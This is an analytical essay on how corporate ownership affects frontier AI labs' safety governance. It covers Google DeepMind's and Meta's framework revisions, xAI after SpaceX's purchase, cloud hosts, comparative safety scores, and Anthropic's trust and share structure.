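In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named three councils that might approve the response plan for a model that crossed an alert threshold: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company applied the framework.

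In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) dropped these names and a sentence explaining that a response plan might involve "putting deployment or further development on hold" until safeguards were adequate. Version 3.1 did not restore the names or the sentence.

The table compares the three editions. The approval rules apply to models that have reached one of the framework's thresholds.

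| Matter | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reviews the risk | Three councils named as examples | Unnamed "governance function" | Unnamed "governance function" |
| Releases needing approval | General public release | All external releases, and large-scale internal use for AI research risks | All external releases, and high-risk internal use for AI research and control risks |
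| Putting work on hold | Mentioned as an option | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Rivals' safeguards | Considered when setting security levels | Also considered when approving releases | Also considered when approving releases |
| Recommended security at misuse thresholds | Level 2 on a scale by RAND, a research institute | Level 2 | Level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals |

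The missing sentence matters less for releases than for development, because Google still promises not to release a model that has reached a CCL until the governance function accepts the risk. The newer editions state that safeguards on a model's use are not a condition for developing it further. Security against theft is still a condition, so poor security could in principle justify halting development.

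Version 3.1 also tightened some wording. Version 3.0 put "for example" before its conditions for accepting a risky model, which left Google free to accept one on other grounds. Google deleted those words in April 2026.

The same edition added a one-paragraph governance section. Google writes that it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and has procedures for escalating concerns. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the lower thresholds and better security but calls the governance section thin. The reviewer objects that the section does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

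Google (2025) said in a report to the OECD that its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews early safety assessments to guide a model's development. The council later reviews test results, and its decisions "inform releases". That phrase could mean that the council can veto a release, or that it only advises the executive who decides.

The framework does not mention Alphabet's board of directors or require Google to tell the board when a model reaches a CCL. It requires "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review each updated edition, along with an assessment of whether Google has followed the framework. These bodies could include Alphabet's board or could all be committees of managers. Google "aims" to tell the relevant government authorities if a model poses a serious risk to the public that Google has not dealt with.

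OpenAI has named the chair of its equivalent body, the Safety and Security Committee, and must tell California before changing the committee's powers. Google's framework contains nothing comparable, so outsiders would probably not learn if Google moved the final decision from a safety council to a product executive.

There is no public evidence that Alphabet asked for the councils' names to be removed. Google may have reorganised the councils, or its lawyers may have wanted fewer specific promises, since California's SB 53, which would fine developers for violating their published frameworks, was awaiting the governor's signature when version 3.0 was published.

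The reviewer also noticed that version 3.1 says "Google" where earlier editions said "Google DeepMind", which suggests that the framework has become a policy of the whole company. Google (2026) similarly lists it among company-wide policies, such as those on child safety, medical information and security.

### The late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's limits and safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported two weeks later that this appeared to break several promises. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, pointed to commitments Google made to the Biden administration in 2023 and under a G7 code of conduct in 2024. Google had also promised at a summit in Seoul to be transparent with the public about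 its safety evaluations, with some exceptions.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the model card when the model became generally available. Google published a card in mid-April, before general availability. The card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, and experts told TechCrunch that it contained little detail.

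Google's distinction between experimental and general releases is reasonable for a trial with a few hundred users. But within days Google had opened this model to everyone who used its Gemini app, so people were relying on it before they could read about its safety tests.

Fortune also asked whether the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States had tested the model. Google did not answer this question in its statement, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. Later that month, Google reported to the OECD on how it was following the G7 code, and referred readers to its technical reports and model cards for its safety test results.

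The late card did not by itself violate the Frontier Safety Framework, which covered disclosure to governments and did not promise the public a card for each model. If Doshi was right that Google had finished its safety tests, the company skipped only the publication. The missing card mattered because outsiders could not check Doshi's claim at the time.

The reports do not describe Alphabet ordering an early release. Competition with OpenAI could explain the hurry just as well, and Google DeepMind's own managers wanted to win. Google has since improved its practice and now publishes safety reports under the framework alongside its model cards, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*.

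### Stronger procedures and less independence

Google DeepMind's procedures have become stronger in several ways since the merger. Google's security teams protect the models from theft around the clock, and dedicated staff watch for employees who might leak them. Specialist teams attack the models to find weaknesses. For Gemini 1.5, outside groups, including a government body, designed their own tests, and some worked on them full-time. Google's size probably helped, because a separate DeepMind would have had to pay for all this itself.

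A developer can write a safety framework without a corporate parent. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before Google DeepMind did, and new laws have since given all three a reason to add detail. Google DeepMind might have written much the same rules as an independent company, so it is hard to attribute the content of its framework to its integration into Google.

The loss of independence is easier to attribute to Alphabet. DeepMind sought a separate legal structure, and Alphabet refused. The councils named in 2025 all belonged to Google or Google DeepMind, and the framework gives no outside body a say in whether Google releases a model. Google's stake in Anthropic, by contrast, gives Google no say in choosing Anthropic's directors.

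Integration into Google has therefore probably improved the lab's routine safety work but left it with less protection in a serious dispute. Google's procedures should catch many risks that a smaller company would miss, and they may work well when safety requires little sacrifice. If a council wanted to hold back a Gemini model that Google's executives badly wanted to release, its members would be opposing their own employer.

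## Whether labs with a corporate parent are more cautious

A corporate parent could plausibly make an AI lab either more or less careful. A parent usually has a well-known brand, customers in regulated industries, a large legal department and other businesses that an AI scandal could damage. It also has the resources to delay a release. But it has products that depend on the lab's next model, and it can overrule staff who want to hold that model back. Google seems to have shown both tendencies, holding back LaMDA but hurrying to release Bard.

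Published commitments are a poor way to tell whether a corporate parent makes a lab more cautious or quicker to launch. A careful parent's lawyers would avoid promises that a regulator or court could enforce, so its safety framework might be short and full of qualifications. A parent that wanted freedom to launch quickly would also want a framework like that.

Compliance and incidents should be better evidence. If parents make labs careful, the labs would probably keep their promises, have fewer serious incidents and remove harmful features quickly. If parents put their products first, labs would probably cut tests short before important launches and keep popular features even after people complain. Meta and xAI are useful cases because both rewrote their frameworks after a change of leadership or ownership.

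### Meta's framework before and after a change of leadership

Meta's AI lab is a division of Meta, so it has no separate owner or board to protect it from the advertising business. In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also led the team that developed its language models, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

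Before that reorganisation, Meta (2025) had published a framework for handling dangerous models. If a model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could lead to catastrophe, and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would rate it "critical" and stop developing it. If a model gave an attacker significant help without making the whole attack possible, Meta would rate it "high" and not release it until it had reduced the risk.

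In April 2026 Meta replaced this with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which changed the instruction for critical models from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations" and the one for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of expert grades published by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, lists Meta among the companies that have weakened their promises to pause.

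The detailed rules only partly support that criticism. The 2025 edition allowed Meta to resume work on a critical model once it had "identified" adequate safeguards, while the 2026 edition also requires Meta to put them in place and check that they work. A model can now count as critical if continued development could "substantially contribute" to an attack, a lower threshold than the earlier "uniquely enable". Meta also added loss of control to the risks it covers. The new edition could therefore stop development of more models, but stopping is no longer the plain default, and the main table allows development to continue if risks are within "acceptable levels", which it does not define.

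Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new edition more rigorous, and it does improve accountability in one respect. In 2025 an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases, whereas now the chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk assign the risk level and decide on deployment. But the chief AI officer, Wang, supervises the director, so if he still leads model development, the executive who most needs a launch also has the final say on whether it is safe.

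The new leadership may have shaped these changes, but new laws in California and the European Union also gave Meta reasons to describe its procedures in more detail. Neither edition includes a change log that would show how much each contributed.

Meta's most serious reported incidents fall outside the framework, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta handles other harms through separate procedures. The index's reviewers cite a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. Having a brand to protect and a legal department evidently did not prevent these incidents, though it might have prevented others that never became public.

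The reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids the signer to criticise the company. This is some of the better evidence against the idea that a parent's lawyers make a lab safer, because lawyers who protect the company from embarrassment may also discourage the employees most likely to report a problem.

### xAI before and after SpaceX bought it

SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 left Musk in control of the lab but gave it a parent with lawyers, an established rocket business and, after the listing, public shareholders. The deal is therefore a test of whether such a parent makes a lab more careful when its leader stays the same.

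xAI's record before the sale was already weak. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework that applied only to future models and promised an update within three months. The final version took six. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had by then dropped the draft's capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. This was not a breach, because Grok 4 had been in training since about September 2024. But xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results.

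The final version, which xAI (2025) published in August, had two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's neutral answers with those it gives under pressure to lie. The honesty condition was very lenient, but anyone with the results could check whether xAI had met it.

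xAI (2025) kept both numbers in December, in the last edition before the sale. It also let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation.

In the first edition after the sale, dated 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) removed the numbers and the test names. It also removed the specific promise about anonymous reports of breaches, though it still lists "employee escalation" as a way to learn of incidents. The governance section is now one paragraph and names no person or committee that can stop a release.

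Other parts became stronger. xAI added manipulation to its main risks and now plans its security against state-sponsored attackers, whereas the December edition mentioned only a "motivated non-state actor". It also promises to develop or release a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it has not published limits, so outsiders cannot tell which risks it would consider unacceptable.

Much of the new wording comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so regulation explains many of the additions. xAI's removal of the numbers is harder to explain. Lawyers might have wanted fewer promises that a court could test, and managers fewer obstacles to a model launch. There is no public evidence that SpaceX asked for the change.

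The handling of Grok's images is more informative. Users generated sexual images of real people, including minors, which is partly why the index's reviewers gave xAI a failing grade for current harms. As of December, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about such images, according to SOURCE // NEWS's *SpaceX Lists Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as Regulatory Risk in IPO Filing*. SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI in February, so at least some of the complaints predate its ownership.

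SpaceX warned in its May prospectus that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, could bring regulatory trouble. This suggests the modes were still available three months after the purchase. A parent that put its reputation first would probably have removed them before selling shares to the public. SpaceX could also absorb the $530 million cost fairly easily, since Anthropic pays it more than that for two weeks of computing, though the final losses could be larger.

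SpaceX's listing led to more disclosure of xAI's risks without an obvious increase in caution. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, describes the prospectus as one of the most significant views yet into the legal issues of running a frontier AI platform. A private lab would not have had to publish those risks.

### Microsoft and Amazon as hosts of other companies' models

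Microsoft and Amazon are among twelve developers listed as having their own safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Both companies train their own models, but they also sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their clouds, where their power over safety is different.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) aims to identify highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge, and leaves less capable ones to the company's wider AI governance programme. A developer can act on early identification by changing or stopping the training, whereas a company hosting another developer's model receives it already trained.

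A company that hosts another developer's model can protect its own customers through its safety framework, but that framework cannot replace the developer's. Suppose Amazon tested a new Claude model and found that it gave dangerous help with cyberattacks. Amazon could refuse to sell the model, offer it only to customers it had vetted, filter the model's answers or monitor for misuse. It could not order Anthropic to retrain the model or stop using it internally, and Anthropic could still sell it directly or through Google.

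Hosts also have a commercial reason to avoid strict rules, since customers may move to another cloud that offers a model the host has refused. Microsoft reviews OpenAI's flagship models but has not reported refusing any of them. A refusal would be stronger evidence of caution than the reviews alone. The reported test of GPT-4 in India suggests that a host can be less careful than the developer.

The voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 did not resolve this problem. Developers, resellers and chip companies all signed the same promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that future commitments specify which part of the supply chain they apply to. For hosts, that could mean a separate promise about when they will refuse to distribute a model.

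### Comparing the scores

Three studies allow a broader comparison, though they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of twelve frameworks. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept their eight White House commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

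The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five companies answered. The experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the overall score is the average on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an A+ is worth 4.3. Each expert could decide how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators.

| Company | Framework text | White House commitments | Safety index |
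| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | 2.28 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | 0.65 |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | Not graded |

The index also graded Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

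The next table compares established companies and the labs they own with stand-alone companies built around AI. xAI appears as a stand-alone company for the 2025 study of frameworks and as part of SpaceX for the 2026 index. The table omits G42, an Emirati technology group, because the organisation that graded its framework had helped write it.

| Study | Established companies and their labs | Stand-alone AI companies | Stand-alone companies without the top scorer |
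| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework text | 17.2% | 20.4% | 17.0% |
| White House commitments | 53.7% | 52.8% | 46.7% |
| Safety index | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.99 |

The differences are small, and a single company can reverse them. Stand-alone companies lead on framework text and on the index, but they fall behind on both if Anthropic is left out. Leaving out xAI instead raises the established group's index score to 1.40, above that of the stand-alone companies. The result for the White House commitments depends on correcting a probable misprint. The paper lists Adobe at 36.7%, but its published averages imply 50%, the figure used here. With 36.7%, the established group's average drops to 52.3%, just below that of the stand-alone companies.

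Some companies are also hard to classify. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. If it counts as a lab with a parent, the index averages become 1.06 for labs with parents and 1.54 for the others.

Comparing only four companies gives a clearer result. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no parent company, both score higher than Google and Meta in all three studies. But four companies is a small sample, and OpenAI and Anthropic also share other traits that could explain their scores.

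### What else could explain the scores

Size is one alternative explanation, since large AI developers may have more safety staff and attract more public attention. The six companies with the highest White House scores all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes safety guidance. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The six were OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, so membership predicts the scores much better than ownership does.

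How long a company has worked on its safety policies may also affect its score. Companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. They think the promises already suited the first group's business better. Anthropic has been revising its framework since 2023, while Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025, so a higher score for Anthropic's text may partly reflect its longer experience.

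Anthropic and OpenAI might do well because of their founders' views, since both companies began with safety as a stated purpose. But a founder's stated concern is not enough. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports his testimony that a company seeking profit could not be safe. He later acknowledged that his company xAI seeks a profit, and xAI has one of the lowest scores in the index.

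All three studies reward disclosure. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for work that a company kept private, which lowers the scores of secretive companies such as Apple (13%) whether or not they are careful. They also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct undermined the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

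The index is also a flawed test of whether ownership affects caution, because it partly grades ownership itself. One indicator measures whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and a lab owned outright by an ordinary corporation will struggle to score well on it however carefully it tests its models. This accounts for part of Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind.

The risk assessment grades avoid most of this problem because they cover tests that companies have carried out, not promises or legal structures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+, so having a parent made no visible difference among the leading developers on this measure. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-, so grades vary widely among labs inside larger companies.

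Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). SpaceX bought xAI in that period. But the institute also added indicators for serious incidents and military use, xAI did not answer the survey for the first time, and the institute stopped collecting evidence before xAI published its June framework. xAI's drop is consistent with a parent making a lab less careful, but the image scandal could explain much of it.

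The best test would be a lab that already had a safety framework and then came under new control. xAI does not qualify because Musk stayed in charge, and Google bought DeepMind ten years before DeepMind published a framework. The evidence gives no good reason to expect a parent company, by itself, to make a lab safer or more reckless. The business the parent wants to protect and the person who controls the parent probably matter more.

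### Investors who want more caution

When a parent company is listed, outsiders can also take safety concerns to its investors. Before SpaceX published its prospectus, several nonprofits warned investors about xAI's safety record, according to WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI’s Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX’s*. One of them was Guidelight AI Standards, co-founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley. Hedley said xAI had the worst practices "nearly across the board" among frontier developers. He argued that this exposed SpaceX to a greater risk of regulation and lawsuits.

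The warning was an appeal to investors rather than a demand from them. SpaceX listed its shares anyway, and xAI's next framework had fewer measurable limits than its previous one. The warning may have affected what investors were willing to pay or what SpaceX disclosed, but neither effect would show that xAI became more careful.

Shareholders can make a more formal request by putting a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, such as one asking for a report on AI risks. These votes are usually advisory in the United States, so the board can ignore even a majority. At SpaceX, a proposal that Musk opposed would have no realistic chance of passing if he still has about 81% of the votes.

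The overall result can therefore understate support among other shareholders. A proposal that won 10% of the vote at SpaceX would have the support of just over half the votes that Musk does not hold. Zuckerberg's extra votes have the same effect at Meta. No single shareholder has comparable control of Microsoft or Amazon, so votes there better reflect what investors as a whole want. Even so, a successful request for a report would only improve disclosure, unless the board also changed how the company tests or releases its models.

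## Anthropic's safeguards against its shareholders

Outside shareholders have little more voting power at Anthropic than at Meta or SpaceX, but Anthropic presents this limit as protection for its mission. Its charter divides control between the seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Together they can elect every director.

Anthropic has five classes of stock, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The public can buy only Class A.

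| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public shareholders, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
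| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote fills the other three board seats and decides most other matters that go to shareholders.

### Shares without votes

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but they hold Class N shares, which do not let them vote against a director who delays a model. If either sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes. This would not threaten the founders, because all Class A shares combined never get more than 49.9% of the votes.

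A backer without voting rights can still influence Anthropic through its contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic redacted the targets in its filing. A safety pause that cut sales might therefore delay some of Google's money, even if nobody at Google asked for a faster release.

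The listing has weakened this pressure. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and Google has only $10 billion of financing left to provide. Mowshowitz puts the cash Anthropic already had in October at $131 billion. Together these sums would cover the next year's purchase and lease payments more than three times over, so no single backer could quickly leave the company short of money.

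### The limits of public benefit status

As a public benefit corporation (PBC), Anthropic must balance profit against its public purpose, which gives its directors a legal defence if an investor complains that a delayed launch cost money.

The same defence also protects directors who put profit first. Delaware courts accept a board's balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a sensible person could approve. After weighing a month of extra testing against lost sales, a board could lawfully skip the testing.

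Only shareholders, the group with the most to lose from a delay, can sue to enforce a PBC's balancing duty. In a listed company, they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A user or a member of the public harmed by Claude cannot bring this kind of claim, although the duty exists partly for their benefit.

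### How the trust got its majority

When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, the trustees could elect one of the company's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). New investment could therefore cause investors to lose their board majority sooner.

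In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given directors chosen by the trust a majority on its board. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted that another director, Jay Kreps, stepped down less than six weeks later.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trustees had still not filled his seat in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares had chosen. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, normally breaks ties, so he would have decided if the two groups had disagreed. For more than four months the trust had a right to a majority but did not have one, though the trustees could have changed this by filling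 the seat.

### Who the trustees are

The sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. A person familiar with the arrangement told the reporter Cory Weinberg that they receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and no shares. Neither Amazon nor a public shareholder can vote a trustee out.

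Four of the five seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October.

Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought foreign policy and economic disruption were well represented among the trustees, but the danger of losing control of AI less so. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees do not test models, so they may not need to be specialists, but they must recognise when an executive's assurances about a model are weak. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has an alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, to help it recognise weak assurances.

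The trust's influence is mostly indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic denies in its prospectus that the trustees have authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as a body concerned with extreme events that could ensure executives have reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first. Under the charter in force before the listing, the trustees were also entitled to advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

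### The trust and the Responsible Scaling Policy

The trust has more specific powers under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP). The current edition (2026) sets different rules for changing the policy and for applying it.

- **Changing the policy:** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT".
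- **Accepting ordinary risks:** Those two executives approve the Risk Report, which explains whether a model's benefits justify its dangers. The board and the trust see it afterwards.
- **Relying on rivals' risks:** If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report.
- **Outside review:** The trust can require one, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers.

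Suppose Anthropic finds that a new Claude model could help with serious cyberattacks, but a rival already sells an equally capable one. The executives could not approve the release on that argument alone, and the trustees could refuse. This is the trust's clearest veto over a safety decision. Investors might also press hardest on this kind of decision, because a rival would be taking sales while Anthropic waited.

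The veto has two weaknesses. The policy leaves judgement calls about its meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also one of the two executives approving the report. That officer could avoid the rule by deciding that the comparison with rivals did not play a "major role". The board could also delete the rule after consulting the trustees, even if they objected. The trustees could then replace the directors they elect, but that might come too late for the model in question.

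The officer must also check major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the RSP. This review could stop a cloud company from getting terms that conflict with the policy, if the officer is willing to turn down the business.

### Who can override the trust

For years critics doubted whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do anything that investors opposed. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published how large a majority this required. If Amazon, Google and a few funds could form that majority, the trust would have been independent only as long as they tolerated it. Investors might not even have needed to vote, since trustees who knew they could be overruled might have avoided opposing them.

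Anthropic explained the override as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. Trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue their own aims, and somebody has to be able to remove them. The company said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. This is a reasonable case for an override, but it did not address Stein-Perlman's complaint that outsiders could not judge how easy the override was to use.

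The issue was still open in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. loops found no such power in the charter of September 2026 and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus on 26 October.

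Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Amazon and Google have no votes, and public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so an override by investors alone looks very unlikely while the founders' share exists. If Mowshowitz is right, the risk is now that the founders and employees will combine against the trust.

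Outside investors could still influence the trust through the employees. Staff own ordinary shares as well as their special voting stock, so a long safety halt could cost them a lot of money. At OpenAI in 2023, staff who were waiting to sell shares helped defeat the board. Anthropic's employees could cast a formal vote as well as threaten to resign. Rijo adds that employees lose the voting stock if they leave for a competitor, so a researcher who moved to a rival in protest would give up a vote.

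### The founders' share

Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the founders' 50.1% of the vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot form a majority, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders. New stock sales do not dilute the founders' voting share, which lapses only after their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

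The founders are also large shareholders. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Together they own about a tenth of the company, judging by Lichtenberg's figures. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces what they would personally gain from a faster launch. But they would still gain from the shares they keep, and a founder who plans to fund charities with the rest also has a reason to want those shares to be valuable.

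After the founders' share lapses, Class A shareholders will elect the directors the trust does not choose. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, so an investor who bought a large stake could not replace all the shareholder-elected directors in one year. The trust would still choose the majority, so its independence will matter more then than it does now.

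### What Anthropic told investors about safety and profit

Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its leaders might make decisions that hurt the company's finances, even over the long term, and lower the shares' value. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the warning. An investor who then bought shares would find it hard to claim later that Anthropic had not disclosed the risk.

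The warning allows Anthropic to put safety ahead of profit but does not commit it to doing so. Elsewhere in the prospectus, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the company acknowledges that its success depends on having leading models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warns it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended.

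Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and how much it would sacrifice for safety. He thinks the business plan depends on AI that speeds up AI research, and notes that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. A company seeking investors has a reason to sound normal, so the prospectus may understate how much Anthropic's leaders would give up. It may also be accurate, and only a decision that required a sacrifice would show which is true.

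### What public shareholders can still do

Anthropic told buyers of Class A stock that they generally would not affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". They can still sell their shares on the stock market. This takes no money out of Anthropic, because another investor pays for the shares, but if sales lower the price, the company's next share issue will raise less. Axios suggested in June that some investors may already value the stock at a discount because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

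The share price also affects employees. An employee with 10,000 shares held stock worth $830,000 at the offer price, which would be worth $600,000 if the price fell to $60. Anthropic might have to grant more shares to keep that employee from leaving. Executives who worry about losing researchers would have a reason to avoid a long delay, even if no shareholder had asked them to. This may be the strongest pressure public investors can apply, and none of the voting arrangements blocks it.

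Shareholders can also sue over misleading statements. If Anthropic falsely announced that it had completed a safety test, and the share price fell when the truth came out, investors could try to recover their losses. That gives the company a reason to be accurate about safety, though it might also make its lawyers prefer vaguer promises.

### Safety-minded backers and Gulf money

Anthropic's first defence was to choose sympathetic investors. According to the Longterm Wiki, its early backers included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Both have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do good and has put much of its money into AI safety. Such backers could help a cautious company start without asking it for anything, which makes their effect hard to detect.

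Early investors' influence was unlikely to last, because later funding rounds were far larger and shares can be sold. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent effective altruist, once held about 8% of Anthropic. Its bankruptcy estate sold the stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The buyers did not have to share the concerns of Anthropic's founders.

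By 2025 Anthropic needed more money than sympathetic donors could provide. That July, WIRED published a leaked message in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich authoritarian rulers and said he was not thrilled about it. But he thought that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for running a business.

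In the memo, Amodei worried that the prospect of investment in future rounds would give these states some soft power over Anthropic and make later demands harder to refuse. He proposed taking what money he could get without conditions and refusing if the investors later asked for more. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the funding round that September.

Because it needed capital, Anthropic had changed its view of whose money it would accept. The memo shows that Amodei thought even a small stake could be harmful, though the investor had no control. It does not show that a Gulf investor asked for a change to the RSP, or that Anthropic made one.

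### Whether the founders still answer to anyone

A company that can ignore shareholders who want it to move faster can also ignore those who want it to be more cautious. The Jerusalem Post's report gives the example of Meta, which in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Activist shareholders had raised the issue at annual meetings for years but could not win because of Zuckerberg's extra votes. Anthropic's shareholders would be in much the same position if they thought Claude was unsafe.

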